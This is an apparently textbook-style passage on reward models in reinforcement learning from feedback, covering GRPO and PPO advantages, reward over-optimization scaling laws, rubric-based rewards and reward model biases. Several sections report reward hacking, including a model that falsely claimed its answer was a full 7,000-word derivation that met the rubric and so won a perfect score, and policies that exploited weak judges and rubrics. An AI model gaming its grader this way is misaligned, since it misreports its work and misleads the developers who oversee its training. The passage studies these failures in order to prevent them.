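Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, the simplest of them. The reward model scores only the finished response, so every token before the last gets a reward of zero. A second network, the value model, reads the unfinished response and predicts its final score. The advantage of each token is the final score minus the prediction made just before that token:

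$$A_t = R - V(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $R$ is the final score and $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. Suppose the value model predicts 3.5 for answer D until the false claim that the sky reflects the sea, and 1.2 afterwards. D's final score is 1.0, so every token up to and including the false claim, even the opening words, gets the same advantage of −2.5. The tokens after the claim get only −0.2.

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also trains a value model to predict the final score as the response is written. PPO usually uses the change in this prediction from one token to the next, so a low score counts more against the tokens where the prediction fell. It also limits each update so that a few extreme scores can't change the policy too much at once. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the response, moving it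 further in the same direction brings no benefit.

The value model is a considerable expense. In Lee and colleagues' setup it started as a copy of the SFT model, so it was as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. It has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

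The four sky answers have a mean score of 3.475 and a standard deviation of 1.62. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty separately, so the table uses the raw scores.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 1.725 | 1.06 |
| B | 4.6 | 1.125 | 0.69 |
| C | 3.1 | −0.375 | −0.23 |
| D | 1.0 | −2.475 | −1.53 |

Training makes A and B more likely, C slightly less likely and D much less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so any correct sentences in D become less likely along with the false one.

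Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the advantages. If each score were 3 higher, at 8.2, 7.6, 6.1 and 4.0, the mean would also rise by 3. Differences in offset between prompts therefore cause no problems here, though they would with a fixed threshold. But if all four answers are wrong, the one the reward model scores highest still gets a positive advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in score. Suppose four answers to another prompt score 4.7, 4.6, 4.6 and 4.5. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.2 points between the best and the worst counts for more than the gap of 4.2 between A and D. Such a small gap may not reflect a real difference in quality, so some developers leave out the division. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Nemotron 3 Super*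 (2026) reports that NVIDIA guarded against this by removing prompts that the SFT model consistently answered correctly, then arranging the rest by difficulty.

GRPO has become a common choice. Of the rubric-based methods that Shan and Shao list, nine use GRPO or an extension of it, and four use PPO or an extension.

### When the reward model falls behind the policy

A developer normally trains the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, on responses from the SFT model or other early models. The policy then changes at every step while the reward model stays the same. After a few hundred steps, the policy may write answers that are much longer than any in the reward model's training data, or organized in a way that no labeller saw. The reward model still returns a score, but the labels provide less and less evidence that the score is right. Lee and colleagues call such a reward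 model "stale". The KL penalty slows this drift by keeping the policy's responses closer to the kind the reward model was trained on.

The direct remedy is to pause training, collect labels for responses from the latest policy, and train a new reward model before continuing. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this about once a week with new human comparisons. Lee and colleagues object that the process takes a lot of time, although AI labels make it much cheaper. They estimated in 2023 that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67. Their summary dataset has 92,000 pairs, so a new set of the same size would cost about $5,500 with AI labels and $62,000 with human ones. A developer would probably need far fewer new pairs each time if they were added to the old data.

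Rubrics can become outdated too, even though they aren't fitted to a policy's responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it. For example, a rubric that gives credit for including an example might separate good answers from bad ones at first, but not once the policy adds an example to every answer.

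Some systems therefore update the rubrics during training. Shan and Shao describe one, EvoLM, which builds preference pairs from the policy's outputs. It looks for rubrics that lead a fixed judge to score the preferred response well above the other. The fixed judge gives the system some stability. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubrics and the policy change together, each can reinforce the other's errors, and the criteria can drift away from what the developer wanted.

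### Letting a prompted model give the reward

Lee and colleagues proposed a different remedy, direct RLAIF, in which a general language model grades each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so no separate reward model has to be trained. For summaries, the prompt describes the model as an expert rater and defines 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. It then gives the original post and the summary, and ends with "SCORE:".

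The grader doesn't write out an assessment. The training program reads the rescaled probability of each grade, as it would for a soft label, and calculates the average grade:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\,|\,x,y)$$

If the grader gives a summary probabilities of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the weighted average is 7.1. A second summary might get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 6.7. The most likely grade is 7 in both cases, but the average still distinguishes the two summaries. The program then rescales the average to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

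The researchers tested direct RLAIF on summaries and helpful conversation, using the small model PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the grader. For summaries, they compared direct RLAIF with ordinary RLAIF in which the same model had labelled the pairs ("same-size RLAIF").

| Human raters' verdict | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Summaries: same-size RLAIF preferred to SFT | 68% | 59% |
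| Summaries: direct RLAIF preferred to same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |
| Helpful conversation: direct RLAIF preferred to SFT | 66% | – |

Raters preferred direct RLAIF to the SFT model about as often as they preferred ordinary RLAIF with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large, although they didn't compare the two kinds of RLAIF policy side by side.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement over same-size RLAIF. The grader's score is used directly as the reward, so nothing is lost in training another model to copy it. There is also no reward model to become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from its training data. Their experiment can't separate these reasons, and there are other possible ones, including position bias. PaLM 2 Extra-Small often chose a summary by its position, so averaging the two orders must have left many of its labels close to 50–50. When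 it grades one summary at a time, there is no order to influence it.

The experiment may also overstate the harm staleness usually does. The reward model was trained on OpenAI's dataset, whose summaries came from other models, so from the first step it was scoring text somewhat unlike its training data. A developer who builds preference pairs from the policy's own responses would start with training data closer to the text being scored, and might gain less by switching to direct grading.

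The main disadvantage of direct RLAIF is the amount of computation it needs. Ordinary RLAIF uses the large labeller only before reinforcement learning begins. Labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 comparisons, after which a small reward model does the scoring. Direct RLAIF needs the grader for every response. Lee and colleagues trained for eight passes through a dataset with about 117,000 training posts, which requires roughly 930,000 grades at one summary per post. They chose PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the grader to save compute, because PaLM 2 Large would have needed far more. The developer therefore chooses between a small model's judgement of the policy's current responses and a large model's judgement of older ones.

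A grader that stays unchanged during training also keeps the same weaknesses. It can't become outdated the way a reward model trained on an earlier policy's responses can, but if it scores confident summaries higher than accurate ones, it will reward confidence at every step.

### Several graders in one run

Developers now usually combine several kinds of reward, since a general chat model needs both preference training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style and qualities that are hard to measure, while reinforcement learning with automatic checks improves performance where answers are verifiable.

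When Moonshot AI's Kimi team released K2 in 2025, it described combining program-checked rewards with a model's judgments as the main challenge. A program can check maths and competition programming, but not a research report. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, K2 received a pass-or-fail reward on checkable tasks. On subjective tasks, such as creative writing, K2 acted as its own critic and compared pairs of responses against rubrics. Moonshot kept refining the critic during training, using results from the checkable tasks. That should help the critic keep up with the policy, though getting better at judging maths may not make it better at judging fiction. A model that grades itself is also likely to overlook its own habits.

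NVIDIA trains its models on many environments at once. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the smallest model in the family improved steadily on a wide range of benchmarks during a single such run. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA trained the next model on 21 environments, including maths, programming, safety, chat and puzzles. Training on all of them together gave stable gains, while training on one at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

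By the time of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA was using different graders for different tasks within one training stage. For competitive programming, the system compiles and runs the policy's code and gives a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. A reward model grades conversations. In the later training of specialised teacher models, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash checks answers to maths and science questions, because a correct answer can take many forms.

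These graders use different scales, but GRPO largely removes the problem when each prompt has only one grader. If 4 of 16 programs pass their tests, the passing ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. These advantages are in the same range as those for the sky answers, even though the programs were scored 0 or 1 and the sky answers' scores ranged from 1.0 to 5.2.

Adding two graders' scores for the same response is riskier. Suppose a developer adds a correctness reward of 0 or 1 to a reward model's score. A wrong answer that the reward model scores at 5.2 would beat a correct one that it scores at 3.1. NVIDIA avoided this when it trained a teacher for video questions by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls from 1.0 to 0.95 as the reasoning grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. A wrong answer still gets nothing, however short it is, so the policy can't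 gain by sacrificing correctness for brevity. If the reasoning had the wrong format, NVIDIA replaced the advantage with −5, a much stronger correction than the −1.53 for the worst sky answer.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes three kinds of grader for a model from the Chinese company StepFun. Programs grade verifiable tasks, and a generative reward model grades most others by estimating how likely the response is to beat a fixed reference response. The reward model lowers this estimate for responses that are too long. Like the method NVIDIA used for its conversation teacher, this takes only one comparison per response. The weakness is that once the policy wins nearly every time, all the estimates are close to 1, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain.

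For research reports, StepFun used a judge that marked each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the "partially satisfied" verdicts often didn't match experts' preferences. StepFun therefore converted the three verdicts into a binary reward, which it says made learning faster and brought the policy closer to what experts wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead gives the middle category half credit. It also lets a rubric combine a judge with automatic checks. For some criteria, the judge compares the response with a reference answer and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. For others, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a tool scores it. If a response contains both a calculation and an explanation, the tool can therefore check the calculation exactly while the judge scores the explanation.

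These graders must be fast enough to keep up with the policy. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA retrained its generative reward model with a penalty on the length of its reasoning. The penalty and a method for generating several tokens at a time together made training substantially faster.

A single environment is sometimes enough. The five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* each used one dataset. Training on software engineering raised the model's score on a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on single requests with complex constraints raised its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 8.3 points. These runs started with a finished model that had already gone through broad training, and each trained only a small set of added weights while the original ones stayed fixed. NVIDIA found losses when it trained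 on one environment at a time, but it did so at an earlier stage, with a model fresh from SFT that still had most of its abilities to develop.

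## What happens when a model is trained too hard against the score

Choosing responses for their high scores also favours those the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose the score is the sum of a response's real quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. A response that scores $s$ points above average is then better than average, in expectation, by only

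$$s\times\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

points. If the error has half the variance of quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is really about 2 points better. In this case a higher score still means a better response on average, however many candidates there are.

Real reward models can fail more badly, with the score rising while quality falls. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in every labelled comparison, for example, the data would contain no evidence that an answer can be too long. This failure is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

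### Measuring the damage without human labellers

Tracking real quality throughout training would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the truth (the gold reward). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward. When the researchers optimized a policy against a proxy, they could check the gold reward at any point without collecting human judgements.

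They optimized in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and left out the usual KL penalty in most of the PPO runs. They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. With the average gold reward of the starting policy set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

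A larger $\alpha$ means quality rises faster, and a larger $\beta$ means over-optimization sets in sooner. The researchers fitted both numbers to the data separately for each method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying values of n only up to 1,000. They then tested values up to 60,000, and the formula still predicted the gold reward well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

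Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

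The experiment probably understates the problem in some ways, because the proxies learned from perfectly consistent labels and were built from the same family of language models as the gold reward model. Human labels also contain mistakes about what people want, and this design can't measure the effect of those mistakes. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for more capable ones.

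### Light filtering and long training

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can calculate the KL divergence from n alone:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula assumes that the candidates never repeat or tie, so it is an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues treat it as exact. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, always choosing the better one moves the policy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the bound should usually be close for them.

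Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. These invented values show how the gain depends on the number of candidates.

| Candidates per prompt | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

The gain peaks at 0.625 with about 12 candidates and disappears at about 1,400. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, a range that would all be close to the peak, and best-of-4 already reaches 87% of the maximum gain. A filter that keeps the better half of each prompt's candidates moves the policy by at most 0.69 nats, about as far as best-of-4 does. Ordinary filtering with a reasonably good reward model therefore carries little risk of over-optimization.

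The risk is higher with a poor reward model. If $\beta$ were 0.8, the gain would peak at 0.31 with about three candidates and fall to 0.06 with ten.

Best-of-n can't move the policy by more than log n, but reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. According to their formula, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and disappears at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. A run that peaked at step 100 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 270.

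With the same invented values, the peak for reinforcement learning comes at about 20 nats and the gain disappears at about 148. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so these figures don't make it safer. A KL limit that works for one method can be badly wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods were more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

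### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual protection is the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy achieved a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

If they are right, a penalty is a convenient way to hold training back, but it doesn't improve the direction of training. The developer still has to decide how strong to make it, and the proxy reward can't guide that choice because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. The developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as occasional human comparisons or a better judge that is too expensive to use at every step.

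### Starting again with fresh labels

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate how much a developer gains by training a new reward model on the latest policy's responses. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gain is:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.4, a single round to the peak gains 1.79, while four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 4.28. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances can be added together. They expect the result to fail when the rounds become too short. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but the reasoning behind it is sound, since the policy has less time to drift towards any one reward model's errors.

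More rounds with the same reward model don't have this advantage. Suppose a developer trains a policy on best-of-4 responses, then filters the new policy's responses the same way and trains again. If the policy imitates the selected responses perfectly, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-16 and four rounds to best-of-256. In the invented example, the gain would fall from 0.54 after the first round to 0.31 after the fourth. A filter that is safe to use once can therefore become harmful if the developer repeats it without new labels.

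### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move.

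The theory treats each possible response's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. At best, the developer can find the highest-quality response among those $2M$, and its quality rises very slowly with $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Separately, moving a policy by $K$ nats can't raise its average quality by more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies.

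Aouad and colleagues tested the part about labels using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gain in gold reward at any value of n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But a curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at around 95–96%. The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

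If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would increase it by about 12%. At $1 per label, the extra labels would cost $90,000. Doubling the labels from 10,000 to 20,000 would increase the gain by less than 4%. These percentages are rough because the fitted curves also include a constant.

More labels also help little unless the policy can move further. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Doubling the labels therefore justifies adding at most about 0.7 nats to the budget. In best-of-n, that means at most doubling n. If the KL budget is already the smaller limit, the theory predicts no benefit from more labels.

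A developer with money for labels may do better to buy different labels than more of the same. For example, labels for a newer policy's responses could correct errors that only appear during training. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers this case, because in the theory the developer chooses the pairs in advance, without learning from earlier labels, and in the experiment all the training responses came from one unchanging policy. More careful checking can also help, as it did for the Skywork team.

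Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses. They didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning or use human preferences. They could find the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, whereas a developer would have to estimate the best n.

### Distrusting scores that the reward models disagree on

A developer can also use existing labels more cautiously by training an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or training examples. Suppose three of these models, adjusted to a common scale, give one answer scores of 5.4, 5.2 and 2.6, and another answer scores of 4.2, 4.1 and 4.3. The first answer has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.2, but pessimistic selection picks the second because it uses each answer's lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

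This works when reward models make different mistakes on unfamiliar responses, because their disagreement is a warning. It fails when they all make the same mistake, which is likely when the error comes from their shared labels. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles and pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimization, although one of the papers concludes that ensembles don't eliminate it. They also cite a proof that pessimism can succeed where an ordinary reward model fails, if the training data covers the right kinds of response.

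Scoring with three reward models takes three times as much compute as scoring with one. A developer can easily manage that when filtering a dataset once, but may not want to do it at every step of reinforcement learning.

### DPO has the same problem

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimize even though it doesn't use a reward model during training. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, the number that controls how far the policy moves. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

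With all three methods, the policy's win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with the loosest KL constraints often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

A likely reason is that the preference pairs provide very little information about most possible responses. Many different policies can widen the gap between the two responses in a pair equally well, and some of them also raise the probability of poor responses that appear in no pair. A reward model has the same weakness when it scores text unlike its training data.

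IPO, which gives each pair a finite target for the gap, over-optimized less than the other two methods and showed little or no decline with the largest model. RPO also uses finite targets, so it may offer similar protection, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't test it.

The usual training statistics were poor indicators of when to stop. Among models of the same size, summary quality had no clear relationship with the loss or with how accurately the policy ranked preference pairs. The falling probability of chosen responses, which NVIDIA also saw, wasn't a reliable warning either, because quality improved at first as that probability fell and declined only later. A developer using DPO therefore needs to save several versions during training and compare their responses.

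### Exploiting a rubric

The pattern seen with ordinary reward models also appeared with rubrics in several 2026 experiments, even though explicit criteria should make a bad response harder to overrate.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe an especially blatant exploit by a model they trained to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model wrote that its response presented the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response a perfect score of 1.000, and gave 0.648 to another model's response that contained actual formulas.

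After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The model probably picked up the habit before reinforcement learning, during SFT on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. If some of those answers included claims of compliance, reinforcement learning could have amplified them. In a comparison run, the larger model instead gave token-by-token feedback on the smaller model's own responses before reinforcement learning. The search flagged only 1.7% of that model's responses, and regrading lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

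A better grading prompt would have caught this exploit, but someone has to notice an exploit before they can write a prompt that catches it. When the researchers took the instruction to maximize the score out of the SFT stage, the model learned to write outlines of answers, and the judge gave those credit too.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

A more accurate judge is a more general defence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares training against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with training against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

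| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | from 39% to 65% during training | from 63% to 75% during training |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

As training against the weak judge continued, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. The policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 on a separate medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but about one-seventh as often.

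Even an accurate judge can only check the criteria in the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge over its starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, while less than 9% was on criteria that penalized errors or other unwanted content.

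Persuasive writing can't sway a program that replaces the judge, but the program usually checks even less than the judge does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that checks only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. Using a program is a good remedy when the developer cares only about the checked result.

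### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes much of it to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a weighted sum, a medical answer that loses points for burying the advice to call an ambulance can regain them with easy extras. The researchers tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming another rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

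When a 4-billion-parameter model was then trained on the summed reward, its score on the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether it handled the case appropriately fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the experiment, the score fell by about 20 points in the first 50 steps. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

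Giving credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer met all of them raised appropriateness to 34.9. The full method also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached a rubric score of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8, which is better than the weighted sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Plain SFT on example answers from the same collection reached 66.3, though it made the model worse at some other tasks. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so these figures are estimates of what doctors would think.

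### Leaving out part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make the reward harder to exploit by removing a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria from it at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses to a prompt, so the responses' scores are still comparable. A policy that has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion is no longer rewarded for it every time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

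When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics without dropout, which leaves out some of the criteria, its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240. That score then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropout raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science.

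Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and stopping training at the right time would have helped more. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, while the best dropout run averaged 57.4% late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell exactly when quality peaks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to find that point without an outside judge. The researchers had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

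But this signal also depends on the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel, which judged without the rubric, preferred the original model. To detect this damage, a developer has to compare the trained policy with the original model using a judge that hasn't seen the rubric.

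## Biases the reward model passes on

Ordinary filtering poses little risk of over-optimization, but it can still pass a reward model's biases on to the training data. A reward model is biased if it consistently scores one kind of response above another that is just as good. Unlike random errors, a bias pushes every selection in the same direction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much effect a bias has when training changes the policy only slightly. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that show some behaviour, such as using a bulleted list, and let $\Delta$ be how much higher those responses score on average. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, their result becomes:

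$$\text{change in } p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

If half the responses use lists, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the share of lists by about 5 percentage points. If only 1% use lists, the share rises by about 0.2 points. The effect is largest where the policy was evenly split, and unlike over-optimization, it begins with the first selection.

### Length and formatting

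A reward model can learn to reward lists because people like those that make steps easier to follow, just as it can learn to reward length because longer answers tend to be more helpful. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,500 pairs from a public preference dataset released by Skywork AI. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4%.

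Those lists may have been in better answers, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions were rewrites, and they differed mainly in that feature. The models tested favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They liked lists about as often as the reward models did, at least for the short questions in this test. The reward models did much worse on jargon and vague claims, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

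Even a preference that people share can make a dataset repetitive. Suppose half of a policy's answers use lists, and a reward model scores an answer with a list above one without 89.5% of the time. Keeping the higher-scoring of two answers to each prompt raises the share of lists to about 70%. The real shift would probably be smaller, because ordinary answers also differ in quality.

A developer can find some of these biases by counting simple features of responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and measures the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt.

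Attempts to remove a length bias can leave a reward model biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, with three answers to each problem. One was correct and averaged 171 words, one was the same answer padded to about 477 words, and one was wrong and averaged 184 words. An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model, based on DeBERTa, scored the correct answer higher more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did so less often when it was padded.

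Fein and colleagues correct this inside the reward model, in the vector that it uses to calculate the score. They take the average vector for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then remove the part of each response's vector $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the output layer is linear with weights $w$, this lowers the score by $(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. A long answer loses any points the model added for length, or regains any it deducted.

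When the researchers used the corrected models to choose among 64 candidates per prompt, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The accuracy of the chosen maths answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction is probably the best available option for a developer with a ready-made reward model, since it needs no retraining and the researchers tested it on the kind of selection that produces training data.

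A developer who trains a new reward model can also use ODIN, a method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). It splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, then discards the length part before training the policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add training pairs in which the rejected response has been rewritten to exaggerate the unwanted feature. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly by reducing disagreement about vagueness and jargon. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models' initial preference for lists was already about as strong as people's.

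Removing one bias can also make the policy exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and deducted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without the deduction, so the deduction caused both problems.

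One likely reason is that reward models already penalize expressions of uncertainty. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested, including the one used in this experiment, tended to score a wrong answer stated plainly above the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Leaving out such phrases both shortens the response and raises its score.

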